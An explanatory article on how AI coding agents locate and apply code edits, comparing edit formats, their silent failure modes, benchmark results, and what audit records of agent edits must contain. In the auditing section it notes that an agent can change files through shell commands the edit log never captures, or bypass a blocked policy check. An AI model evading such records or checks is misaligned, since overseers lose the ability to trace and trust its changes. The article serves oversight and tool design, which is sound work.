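# Constraining and recording the code edits of AI coding agents

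## How a coding agent changes a program, and what can be checked about the change

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and change source code. A user types a request, and the agent searches the project, alters files, runs commands and reports back, often over dozens of steps and without a person checking each one. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does the rest by offering the model tools, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools.

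The people responsible for the software can add constraints and records to the harness or to the programs it calls. A constraint blocks certain edits, such as those that leave a file that cannot be parsed. A record stores enough information about each edit for someone to work out later who changed what and why. Even together, constraints and records do not guarantee a correct program. An edit can satisfy every constraint and be fully recorded, yet introduce a bug that shows one customer another customer's invoice.

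### An example file, and how a machine reads it

The file below, `invoices.py`, is an invention. It belongs to an imaginary web application in Python.

```python
def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        (invoice_id,),
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
        raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
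    return row[1]

def delete_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        (invoice_id,),
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
        raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

`db` is a connection to a database and `user` is the person who has logged in. `load_invoice` fetches the owner and the total of one invoice, refuses if the invoice does not exist or belongs to somebody else, and otherwise returns the total. Python counts from zero, so `row[0]` is the owner and `row[1]` is the total. The question mark makes this a parameterised query, which means the database receives the invoice number separately from the command and will not run a command that a visitor submits in place of the number. `delete_invoice` repeats the lookup and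 the ownership check word for word before it deletes anything. Programmers often repeat code like this, and the repetition causes problems for editing tools.

To Python the file is at first only a string of characters. A lexical analyser cuts it into tokens, the words and punctuation marks of the language, and the parser takes this stream of tokens as its input, as Python's *Lexical analysis* explains. The line `if row is None or row[0] != user.id:` has fourteen of them, from `if` to the colon, and one more, NEWLINE, for its end. (Language models also write in "tokens", but those are chunks of text from the model's own vocabulary, and their borders need not fall where Python's do.) The parser compares the order of the tokens with the grammar and builds a syntax tree, which shows what belongs with what. For the condition in that line the tree looks like this:

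```
BoolOp: or
├── Compare: is
│   ├── Name: row
│   └── Constant: None
└── Compare: !=
    ├── Subscript
    │   ├── Name: row
    │   └── Constant: 0
    └── Attribute: id
        └── Name: user
```

The node names come from Python's *ast* library, whose `parse()` function produces such trees. The trees leave out comments and spacing. If the tokens don't fit the grammar, the parser stops with a syntax error and produces no tree. A file that the parser accepts is well-formed.

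A type checker uses the tree to check that each operation receives a kind of value it can handle. For example, it would report an error in code that divides a name by a date. Java and Rust compilers reject a program that fails this check. Python does not check types before it runs a program. Separate checkers such as mypy do, but they rely on annotations that programmers add, and `invoices.py` has none, so a checker has little type information to use.

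### One edit from request to commit

Suppose a user asks the agent to let administrators open any invoice, and every `user` has a field `is_admin`. The harness sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request to use a tool, and the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for the company's Claude models. The tools differ between harnesses but mostly provide the same capabilities. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code study of thirteen open-source agents, found that every agent in which the model picks the next step lets it read, search, edit and execute.

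After viewing the file, the model emits a call. In the edit format of Anthropic's *Text editor tool* it has this content:

```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "invoices.py",
  "old_str": "    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:",
  "new_str": "    if row is None or (row[0] != user.id and not user.is_admin):"
}
```

The harness now searches the file for the old text, which serves as the anchor, the part of an edit that shows where it applies. Anthropic asks for exactly one match, but here there are two, because `delete_invoice` contains the same line. A harness built on Anthropic's sample code therefore leaves the file unchanged and returns an error that gives the number of matches. The model tries again with a longer anchor that runs down to `return row[1]`, a line that only `load_invoice` has, and the harness makes the replacement and writes the file. If it had replaced both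 matches the first time, administrators could also have deleted other people's invoices, which nobody had asked for.

The harness then reports success to the model, but this report may not reflect the state of the file. In one mode of Agentless, a research system in Rombaut's sample, the system answers every edit call with the same message that the file has been edited, whatever the call contained, and applies the collected edits only afterwards. A transcript of the conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the file contained at any moment.

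Anthropic suggests checking an edit by running Python's parser on the changed file and by running tests. A test is code that calls the program with a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. For example, a test can check that `load_invoice` raises `PermissionError` when Bob asks for Alice's invoice. Aider, another of the agents that Rombaut studied, runs the tests and a linter (a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code) after an edit. If either fails, Aider sends the error messages back to the model to try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

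What the edit changed is easiest to see in a diff, which lists the removed and the added lines:

```diff
-    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
+    if row is None or (row[0] != user.id and not user.is_admin):
```

A commit adds the change to the project's history. In Git, the usual tool for this, a commit holds a snapshot of the files, an author, a time, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git names each commit by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from all of this content. Altering an old commit therefore changes its hash and the hash of every commit after it. Git takes the author's name from a setting on the machine and does not verify it.

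Harness makers disagree on whether an agent may commit without being asked. Barbaste and colleagues found that between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe dropped its rule against commits and began instructing the model how to make them, including a line at the end of the message that names the agent as co-author. Claude Code and OpenCode still forbid commits that the user has not requested. A commit can combine many edits into one diff. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, keeps a more detailed record by saving the state of the files to a second Git repository after each tool call.

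Every step on this route has room for a constraint and for a record.

| Step | Possible constraint | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the call | Block text after which no valid program could follow | The user's request, the model's name, the call |
| The harness finds the place | Refuse a missing or ambiguous anchor | The anchor and where it matched |
| The harness writes the file | Refuse certain paths, or ask a person first | The file's hash before and after |
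| Checks run | Reject the edit if a check fails | Which checks ran, on which version, and their results |
| Somebody commits | Refuse a commit without a review | Diff, author, time, hash |

An agent can also edit files without using an edit tool. Mini-SWE-agent has no edit tool, and its model rewrites files with shell commands such as `sed`. Models in other harnesses that offer a shell can do the same unless something blocks them. A sentence in the prompt does not prevent this. According to the edit tool description that OpenCode sends to the model, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code that tracks reading and found none.

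### Five claims about an edit

"The edit is fine" can mean at least five things, and the administrator change shows how far apart they lie.

The edited file parses. If the colon at the end of the new line were missing, Python's parser would reject the file. The parser accepts or rejects every file without human judgement. But saying that a file parses is a weak claim, because this one would still parse if the whole ownership check were deleted.

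It type-checks. With `user.is_amdin` in place of `user.is_admin` the file still parses, and a checker that knows which fields a user has will catch the slip. This too a machine can decide, always relative to a particular checker and to the annotations it finds. (A few type systems, C++ templates among them, are so expressive that checking could go on for ever, and compilers cut it off at a fixed depth.)

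It passes the given tests. Suppose there are two, one in which an administrator opens Alice's invoice and one in which Bob gets a refusal, and suppose the model had put the brackets elsewhere:

```python
if (row is None or row[0] != user.id) and not user.is_admin:
```

Both tests pass. But when an administrator asks for an invoice that does not exist, the check lets the request through and the program crashes at `row[1]` because there is no row. A machine can always run the tests and, given a time limit, report a result, but that result covers only the inputs somebody thought of, on that run.

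A program that reads only `invoices.py` cannot determine whether the change does what the user intended. The user may have meant "administrators" to include only the staff of the company that runs the site, while `is_admin` is also true for the administrator of each customer's account, and nothing in the file shows which meaning was intended. Even with a complete written specification, an automatic check could not always give an answer, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as specified.

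Another property to check is whether the change is secure. Suppose the code does exactly what the user meant, but the sign-up page copies every submitted field, including `is_admin`, into the new user's record. Before the edit, a visitor who submitted that extra field gained nothing in `invoices.py`, but now the same visitor can read every invoice. The weakness involves two files and depends on what an attacker will try. Here too, no procedure always gives the right answer, although scanners can find many known patterns.

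A machine can always determine whether an edit parses and, with the reservation about C++, whether it type-checks. It can determine whether the edit passes the tests by running them. The other two claims need other kinds of evidence. An edit can also satisfy a later claim among the five without satisfying the earlier ones. For example, Python will run a program that a type checker rejects, and the program may pass every test.

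### What "auditable" requires

Unlike these checks, a record is meant to let somebody find out afterwards how the line with `is_admin` got there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, under which authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted.

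For the invoice edit, a record of "what happened" needs the path and the diff. A log entry showing only that the edit tool ran at 10:02 covers the action, but no one can reconstruct the edit from it. The context includes the first call, which failed because it found two matches. In other cases, a policy check will have blocked the failed attempt, and the auditor then needs to know whether the later successful call bypassed that check. Responsibility usually runs along a chain from the user through the agent to the tool, and an author field containing the name of a build server shows only the last link. If the policy requires a person to approve every change to an ownership check and the log has no field for approvals, Nian and colleagues count compliance as undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

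Older rules for audit logs cover part of this. The American standards body NIST has a control, AU-3, on what such records must contain. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists the required contents as the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. The list omits the instruction behind the event. One can ask a human programmer about it the next day, but once an agent's session ends, the reason for the edit is lost unless the harness has stored the user's request.

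Whether to trust the record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of the one that the firm's policy requires for that message. The log entry proves that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account, but not that the email was authorised, so the claim fails. An "allow this edit?" button in a coding harness produces the same sort of log entry.

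Zhao and colleagues propose defining a claim precisely before anyone opens a log. For example, to test the claim that "a reviewer approved every change the agent made to `invoices.py` in September", an auditor needs the version of the review policy, the exact set of edits and dates, the records and the name of whoever writes each one, and a rule for reaching the verdict. One edit shown to lack approval contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every edit and that each edit was approved. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable. Signatures and hashes cannot show that the records captured every edit, because they protect only the entries that exist. If only the edit tool writes to the log and the model changed `invoices.py` with `sed`, the log will omit that change even if every entry is genuine.

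## Edits located by text or line number

The first attempt to edit `invoices.py` failed because the quoted line occurs there twice. The model could have stated the same change in several other notations, and some of them go wrong without producing an error. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old code C and the new code C′ and returns a description of the change. Patch takes the old code and the description and returns the new code. For all C and C′ the two must satisfy

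Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

so a correct description, once applied, gives exactly the intended file. In a coding agent the model stands in for Diff, and it has to write the description without a finished C′ to compare against. The equation does not cover a description that the model got wrong, or a file that somebody changed after the model read it. What happens then depends on how Patch finds the place.

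### Rewriting the whole file

In the simplest format, the description is the complete new file, and Patch replaces the old file with it. There is no anchor, so a match can't be missing or ambiguous and an offset can't be wrong. But the model has to write all seventeen lines of `invoices.py` to change one, and longer files take more tokens. In *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026), 97 edits computed from known solutions averaged 273.5 tokens as full rewrites and 47.8 as search-and-replace blocks.

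A rewrite always applies, so its mistakes produce no error. The model may drop or alter a line it meant to copy, such as the `raise` in `delete_invoice`. If a colleague saved a fix after the model read the file, the rewrite removes the fix. Some search-and-replace tools can also rewrite a file by accident. According to the editing prompt in *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to programs with several bugs, an empty search block replaces the entire file, so a model that forgets the anchor deletes the rest of the file.

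### Search and replace

To locate an edit by text, the model reproduces the old text exactly, including indentation, and then writes the new text. If the old text is missing from the file or appears more than once, a strict harness returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a clean failure, as opposed to a silent failure, in which the edit is applied in the wrong place and no error is reported.

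A tool that takes the first match instead of refusing can fail silently on the invoice file. Suppose the user asks that from now on only administrators may delete invoices. The model quotes the ownership check, meaning the one in `delete_invoice`, and supplies a new line. The tool searches from the top and stops at `load_invoice`:

```diff
 def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
     row = db.execute(
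         "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
         (invoice_id,),
     ).fetchone()
-    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
+    if row is None or not user.is_admin:
         raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
     return row[1]
```

The file still parses. Customers can no longer open their own invoices, administrators can open everybody's, and every customer can still delete their own. The test in which Bob asks for Alice's invoice passes because Bob is still refused. To avoid this, the model has to quote more lines, including one that differs between the two functions. The four lines above the check are the same in both, so the quote has to include either the `def` line above those or the `DELETE` statement two lines below the check.

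Liu derived the search text mechanically from correct solutions, so no model could have misquoted it, and applied each block at the first match. Eleven of the 97 edits produced a wrong file, all because the search text occurred more than once. These were six of 31 edits to prose, two of 33 to Python and three of 33 to JavaScript. In these cases a correct description did not give back C′, so by the definition above, short anchors combined with first-match application are not an edit format. Althoubi built 640 edits to real Python files, then reindented the files or shifted their lines. Exact matching with a rule to refuse ambiguous anchors put no edits in the wrong place, while a first-match rule misplaced 2.0%.

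OpenCode's edit tool also has an option, `replaceAll`, that changes every match. In the invoice file, it would change both functions. *AT-AT* (2026), a system that improves tools by analyzing records of agents' runs, rewrote OpenCode's description of the edit tool for one benchmark. It deleted the advice to use `replaceAll` for renaming and added an instruction to re-read the file and copy the exact bytes when the old text is not found.

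When a match fails, many harnesses search again less strictly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool with nine successive searches. The first requires an exact match. Later ones ignore trailing spaces, then all differences in indentation, and one requires only that the first and last lines match and the text between them is loosely similar. In Althoubi's disturbed files, loose matching raised the share of edits applied correctly from 17.6% to 97.7%, but 2.3% were applied in the wrong place. For edits in several parts, where each part has a shorter anchor, the share in the wrong place rose to 39.3%.

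It is doubtful that real models need loose matching. In *Hashline vs Replace*, a small benchmark by the developer nwyin, a fallback that tolerated stray spaces and Unicode variants played no part in any of the 114 successful and 20 failed edits. Of the failures, one had a trailing space, about eight had line numbers pasted into the anchor, and about eleven quoted text that was not in the file. Althoubi's disturbances are artificial, but a formatter that reindents a file between the reading and the edit would have much the same effect. For that case, he proposes accepting a loose match only if it is at least 90% similar and scores 20 points higher than the next-best candidate. This rule let through one misplaced edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for unrestricted loose matching. On the invoice file, it would refuse the bare ownership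 check because the two candidates tie.

Cheng and colleagues point out a smaller defect in search-and-replace blocks that a model writes as plain text. Marker lines separate the old text from the new, so if the source file contains such a line, the harness splits the block in the wrong place. A JSON tool call like the one in the previous section avoids this because JSON escapes the characters that would end a string.

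### Unified diffs and bare line numbers

A unified diff, the format that Git prints, gives both a position and some text. For the original request, to let administrators open any invoice, it looks like this:

```diff
@@ -3,7 +3,7 @@
         "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
         (invoice_id,),
     ).fetchone()
-    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
+    if row is None or (row[0] != user.id and not user.is_admin):
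         raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
     return row[1]
 
```

The header means that the excerpt starts at line 3 and is seven lines long, both before and after the edit. The model must get these numbers right and copy three lines of context on each side. GNU patch, the standard program for applying such diffs, looks for the old lines at the stated position first and then above and below it. If the context matches nowhere, patch can drop the outermost context lines and try again, up to a limit called the fuzz factor. If there is still no match, it rejects the excerpt.

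Fuzz can bring the ambiguity back. Suppose the model misquotes `return row[1]` and also writes 12 instead of 3 in the header. With a fuzz factor of two, patch compares only the check and its two neighbours, which are identical in both functions, and picks the copy nearest to line 12, which is in `delete_invoice`. This takes two mistakes at once, and it hardly ever happened in Althoubi's trials. Between 37.5% and 53.6% of the disturbed edits applied as unified diffs, and practically all the rest were rejected. The single misplaced edit in his 8,320 trials came from patch using fuzz.

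Without the context lines, an edit such as "Replace line 6 with the following" identifies its target only by number. The model doesn't reproduce any of the existing text, so the harness has nothing to compare with the file. If the model writes 15 instead of 6, the edit changes `delete_invoice`. If somebody has added an import at the top since the model read the file, line 6 is now `).fetchone()`, and the edit overwrites that. Such a one-line shift led to silent corruption in 99.1% of Althoubi's trials with line ranges. The agent can cause the shift itself, since every edit that adds or removes lines changes the numbers of all the lines below.

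Liu's own format has the same weakness. The model names the lines to copy instead of quoting unchanged code, which saves time because the server can insert them in one step. For the administrator change it would write "copy lines 1 to 5", then the new line, then "copy lines 7 to 17". Correct programs in this format reproduced the intended text in all 482 of Liu's cases. When he randomly shifted each line number by at most one, the share fell to 15.48%. Many such errors break the syntax and the parser reports them, but others leave the syntax valid. With "copy lines 7 to 16", for example, the invoice file loses its last line, and `delete_invoice` then checks the ownership but deletes nothing.

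### The patch format of Codex CLI

OpenAI's Codex CLI goes the other way and drops the numbers. Its tool, `apply_patch`, takes one block of text:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: invoices.py
@@ def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
-    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
+    if row is None or (row[0] != user.id and not user.is_admin):
*** End Patch
```

The line after `@@` is optional and names a class or function as a landmark. The harness finds the landmark, then looks below it for the removed lines and any context. In the code that OpenAI published in 2025, the search tries an exact match first, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and uses the first match it finds. The landmark makes the edit above safe. If it were missing, the search would start at the top of the file, and a patch meant for `delete_invoice` that quotes only the check would change `load_invoice`, as in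 the earlier example. Changes in line numbers don't affect the search as long as the quoted lines are still there.

A model must know the format's syntax to use it. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Can Bölük (2026) tested the format with models from companies other than OpenAI and measured failure rates of 50.7% for xAI's Grok 4 and 46.2% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. He suspects that OpenAI adapts its Codex models to the format.

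### Lines tagged with short hashes

Bölük proposed a format, hashline, that makes line numbers checkable. When the model reads a file, the harness puts a number and a hash of two or three characters in front of each line. With invented hashes, part of the invoice file would read:

```
6:9e|    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
7:41|        raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
8:d7|    return row[1]
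```

The model then writes "replace 6:9e" and the new line, copying only the tag rather than the old code that search-and-replace requires. The harness recomputes the hash of line 6 and rejects the edit if it doesn't match 9e, which catches most wrong line numbers and most stale files. It misses some because two hexadecimal digits allow only 256 values, so a changed line will occasionally keep its old tag.

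Repeated code can cause a less obvious failure. The ownership check on line 15 has the same text as the one on line 6 and therefore the same hash, so its tag is `15:9e`. Suppose a colleague inserts an eight-line function and a blank line at the top of the file after the model reads it but before the model edits line 15. The check from `load_invoice` moves from line 6 to line 15, the hash still matches, and the edit goes into the wrong function. Comparing a hash of the whole file with the one taken at the last read would prevent this, but would also reject some edits that a distant change did not affect.

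### Which formats models write well

A format that fails cleanly is of little use if the model can rarely write it correctly. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on each format and measured how often its first answer passed the tests on four sets of Python exercises.

| Format | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full code | 57.07 |
| Minimal unified diff: line numbers, no context | 14.07 |
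| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 31.13 |
| Unified diff with three context lines | 33.15 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.66 |
| Content anchor, as short as uniqueness allows | 45.68 |
| Content anchor with at least three context lines | 54.43 |
| BlockDiff | 55.98 |
| FuncDiff | 57.32 |

The results in the rows with line numbers are worse than they would be with GNU patch. Cheng and colleagues applied those diffs with their own tool, which uses the line number without checking the context, so a wrong number damaged the code where patch might have found the right place or rejected the diff. Still, the minimal diff remained far behind full code even when the model was shown the line numbers. *SWE-Tester* (2026), a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs, uses search-and-replace because models often get the line numbers in a unified diff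 wrong.

Even with good anchors, a model writing a diff has to produce fragments of code that start and stop in the middle of a statement. Cheng and colleagues think this explains the rest of the gap, and they designed BlockDiff and FuncDiff to remove it. To make a training example, their program parses the old code and divides it into blocks. In BlockDiff these are functions and control structures such as `if` statements and loops, while FuncDiff leaves out the control structures. The program finds the smallest block that contains the change. If the text of that block occurs elsewhere in the file, the program adds the neighbouring blocks, then the enclosing one, until the text is unique.

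For the administrator change, BlockDiff starts from the `if` statement with its `raise`. That text occurs twice, so the program adds neighbouring statements, including `return row[1]`, which makes the text unique. FuncDiff rewrites the whole of `load_invoice`. The harness applies the edit without a parser. It searches for the old block as plain text and replaces it, or rejects the edit if the text is missing or ambiguous. The syntax blocks only affect what the model learns to write, and nothing checks that the new text is a complete block or that the file still parses.

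On exercises longer than 300 tokens, FuncDiff had a pass rate of 40.75% and used 547 tokens on average, compared with 39.75% and 648 tokens for full code. There were only 80 such exercises, so the pass rates are effectively equal. Most of the test programs were far shorter than a typical source file. A model trained on one format may also behave quite differently from a large commercial model that has only been given a description of it.

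Bölük's test is closer to daily use. He took files from the React codebase, introduced small bugs such as a swapped operator or a missing early return, and had sixteen models try to repair them with each of three edit tools: patch, search-and-replace and hashline. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times with each tool. Patch scored lowest for nearly every model, and hashline equalled or beat search-and-replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with patch and 68.3% with hashline.

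nwyin repeated the comparison between search-and-replace and hashline with three models, three languages and twenty tasks per language. Each cell gives the success rate with search-and-replace first and with hashline second, in per cent.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 / 70 | 80 / 85 | 95 / 90 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65 / 50 | 75 / 70 | 45 / 55 |

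Hashline did worse on Python with all three models, and elsewhere neither format came out ahead. Each task is worth five points, so most of these gaps are one or two tasks. The hashline figures also come from earlier runs, and nwyin warns that the sample is too small for statistics.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bölük's most striking gains are over patch, which nwyin did not test. Bölük's tasks are all in JavaScript, while nwyin's replication found its clearest difference in Python. The replication allowed a single attempt, whereas Bölük let the agent work until it stopped, so his agent could recover from failed edits in formats that make retrying easy. nwyin also says that Bölük's benchmark passed type errors back to the model after an edit, which would help with any format, but Bölük's account does not mention this feedback. The evidence suggests that a model can do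 much worse with a format it has never learned, but that between two formats it can write, the choice matters much less than the choice of model.

### What current agents use

Most agents locate an edit by quoting the text to be replaced. Rombaut found that five of the thirteen agents he studied, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, replace an exactly quoted string, and he counts Codex CLI's patch tool as a variant of this method. Gemini CLI and Cline combine a tool that writes whole files with one that searches and replaces. Claude Code, which Rombaut left out because Anthropic had not published its source, also replaces quoted strings, according to Bölük. Rombaut attributes the preference to developers independently finding quoted text more reliable than line numbers, which fits Althoubi's measurements.

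Some harnesses choose the edit format by model. Aider has thirteen formats, and OpenCode offers either string replacement or a patch tool, depending on which the model handles well. This is sensible because some models did badly with patch, but the same agent may reject an ambiguous anchor with one model and take the first match with another. An auditor therefore needs to know which format and matching rule were used.

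Cursor, a commercial code editor, uses a second model to apply the change. Bölük describes it as a fine-tuned network with 70 billion parameters that merges a draft of the change into the file. Patch is then no longer a fixed procedure that gives the same result whenever it is run on the same old file and description, so the record has to include the file the second model produced.

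## Edits located by nodes of the syntax tree

Text anchors fail on `invoices.py` because the ownership check occurs in two functions. The functions have different names, and a parser can find where each one begins and ends. A harness can therefore let the model name the function to change, and look up its lines in the syntax tree. A selector is a name or path that identifies a node, such as `load_invoice`. The selector `Invoice.total` would identify the method `total` in a class `Invoice`.

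Most agents locate edits by searching for quoted text, and even BlockDiff and FuncDiff change the file through plain-text replacements. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, introduces CodeStruct, a pair of tools that work directly on the syntax tree, and compares them with text tools on the same tasks.

The reading tool, `readCode`, returns small files in full. For a large file, it lists the class and function signatures, or returns one complete function or class if given a selector. The selector can be approximate, so `guf` is enough to find `get_user_file`. The editing tool, `editCode`, can insert, replace or remove a node.

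### One replacement in the invoice file

To let administrators open any invoice, the model names the file, the operation and the function, and supplies new code:

```
editCode invoices.py replace_node load_invoice --replacement '
def load_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        (invoice_id,),
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None or (row[0] != user.id and not user.is_admin):
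        raise PermissionError(invoice_id)
    return row[1]'
```

The tool then takes six steps.

1. It parses the file, or reuses a tree that it has kept from an earlier call. The tree has a node for `load_invoice`, which covers lines 1 to 8, and one for `delete_invoice`, which covers lines 10 to 17.
2. It looks for the node that fits the selector. If there is none, it returns the error "Selector not found" and changes nothing.
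3. It measures how far the old node is indented and indents the new code to match. Here the indentation is zero. For a method inside a class, it would normally be four spaces.
4. It replaces the node. (For an insertion it puts the new code after the node, and for a removal it deletes the node.)
5. It checks the changed tree for syntax errors. If it finds one, it returns "Invalid syntax" and leaves the file as it was.
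6. It writes the file and reports success.

The repeated check causes no trouble because the tool never searches for it. But the model had to write eight lines to change one, and it may miscopy any of the other seven. Kiro, Amazon's commercial coding editor, has a similar engine that also offers `replace_in_node` for small changes inside a block. If the harness searches for the old text only within `load_invoice`, the ownership check is unique and the model can quote just that line.

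An edit located by a selector can also overwrite changes made since the model read the file. If a colleague has fixed a line of `load_invoice` in the meantime, a quote of the old line no longer matches, so the edit fails. A selector still matches, and the replacement wipes out the fix, as rewriting the whole file would. Comparing hashes of the function would prevent this, but the published algorithm has no such step.

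Names can be ambiguous too. In Python, a class may define a method twice, once to read a value and once to set it:

```python
class Invoice:
    @property
    def total(self):
        return self._total

    @total.setter
    def total(self, value):
        self._total = value
```

The selector `Invoice.total` matches both the method that reads the total and the one that sets it, because Java allows several methods with the same name and different parameters. Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns an error when a selector matches nothing, but has no branch for a selector that matches twice. A tool that takes the first match could replace the reading method with a new setting method, and the file would still parse. Refusing ambiguous selectors, as a strict harness refuses ambiguous quotes, would prevent this.

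*Edit the Tree* (crisu83, 2026) describes a coding agent, Acolyte, whose error messages include a next step for the model when a selector fails. For example, the suggested step is to refine the pattern if no node matches, or to fall back on a text search if the file type has no parser.

### What the syntax check guarantees

In Kim and colleagues' algorithm, the check in step 5 ensures that the edited tree is syntactically valid. Their phrase "syntactically valid by construction" is slightly imprecise, because the model can write any text as the replacement. If it omits the colon after `is_admin)`, step 4 produces a broken program and step 5 rejects it. Removals also need the check, even though they add no text, because removing the only method from a Python class leaves an empty class body, which Python rejects.

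An edit is valid by construction only if the model supplies a tree instead of text. The agent in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) comes close to this. It writes mathematical proofs in a small language called Minilang, and its editing tool takes pieces of syntax tree and inserts them before a node or into an empty slot. For Python or Java, the model would have to write out every expression as a tree like the one in the first section, which takes far more text than the code itself.

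`editCode` therefore guarantees that when it reports success, the file it wrote contained no syntax error that its parser could detect with the grammar it was using. This guarantee does not depend on selectors. A harness that edits by search and replace can also parse the result before writing it and reject the edit if the parser finds a syntax error.

The guarantee leaves out much that a user would want. For example, the tool would accept a replacement that names the function `load_invoices`, although every caller of the old function would then fail. The guarantee also covers only files written through `editCode`. On 60 tasks that Kim and colleagues examined closely, an agent with both of their tools still made 314 calls to the ordinary text-replacement tool and 609 to the shell.

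### Whether selectors help models solve tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with tests that a correct change must pass. Kim and colleagues gave six models these tasks in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, once with its text tools and once with CodeStruct. The text version also had a map of the project's files and function signatures, which made it a fairly strong baseline. Some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, but the tests were the same for both versions.

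| Model | Solved with text tools (%) | Solved with CodeStruct (%) | Change in input tokens | Change in cost | Failed edits per task, text / CodeStruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 67.2 | −19.1% | −19.5% | 0.85 / 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 62.0 | −31.9% | −32.6% | 1.13 / 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6 | 40.4 | +40.8% | +40.8% | 0.91 / 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2 | 66.2 | −12.5% | −12.1% | 0.91 / 0.22 |
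| Qwen3-32B | 14.8 | 16.0 | −17.5% | −17.4% | 13.01 / 10.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 13.0 | −38.3% | −38.1% | 14.25 / 11.97 |

With text tools, 233 of GPT-5-nano's 500 runs ended without any change to the code, usually after repeated invalid edits or after the agent got stuck in a loop. With CodeStruct, only 36 did, and the model solved 104 more tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model could often identify the change it needed to make but could not express it as a text edit. Its failed edits still increased, because it kept trying in cases where it had previously stopped. Qwen3-8B also had fewer runs that ended without a change, 138 instead of 179, but it solved one task fewer, which suggests that CodeStruct doesn't help when a model can't work out the repair.

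GPT-5 gains only six tasks out of 500 and GPT-5-mini eight, differences that may be chance. When Kim and colleagues took `readCode` away from GPT-5-mini, it failed 54 tasks that it had solved before, but its total fell by only 26, so it must have solved 28 tasks that it had failed with the full tools. With so many tasks changing outcome between two runs, a net gain of six or eight is weak evidence. The cost savings are much larger relative to the totals. All six models date from 2025, and whether stronger successors still benefit is an open question.

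Kim and colleagues' counts show that strong models get fewer errors from `editCode` than from text edits, but they don't establish what went wrong in the text edits. The researchers counted failures by searching the logs for the tool's name followed by "error" or "fail". They attribute the failures of text edits mainly to quotes that are missing from the file or occur more than once. But they found no messages reporting either fault when they searched for them, and they infer that both are rare on this benchmark.

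On a second benchmark, CodeAssistBench, all six models did better with CodeStruct. The benchmark has only 135 tasks, in seven languages, so the 0.8-percentage-point gain reported for four of the models is one extra task each. Qwen3-32B solved six more tasks with CodeStruct but used 29% more input tokens.

### Reading or editing

To separate the effects of the two tools, Kim and colleagues removed each in turn for two models.

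| Tools | GPT-5-mini: solved (%) | GPT-5-mini: cost ($) | Qwen3-32B: solved (%) | Qwen3-32B: cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60.4 | 151 | 14.8 | 56 |
| CodeStruct, both tools | 62.0 | 102 | 16.0 | 46 |
| CodeStruct without `editCode` | 60.6 | 141 | 12.8 | 44 |
| CodeStruct without `readCode` | 56.8 | 109 | 8.2 | 65 |

Removing structured reading hurts performance more than removing structured editing. Without `readCode`, Qwen3-32B went back to searching through text. On the 60 tasks that it had solved with both tools and now failed, it took an average of 74 steps instead of 29. It ran out of context on 45 of them, compared with nine before. On one task in Django, a web framework, the agent needed 21 steps to find the right method with text tools and two with CodeStruct's selectors. Its first edit succeeded in both cases.

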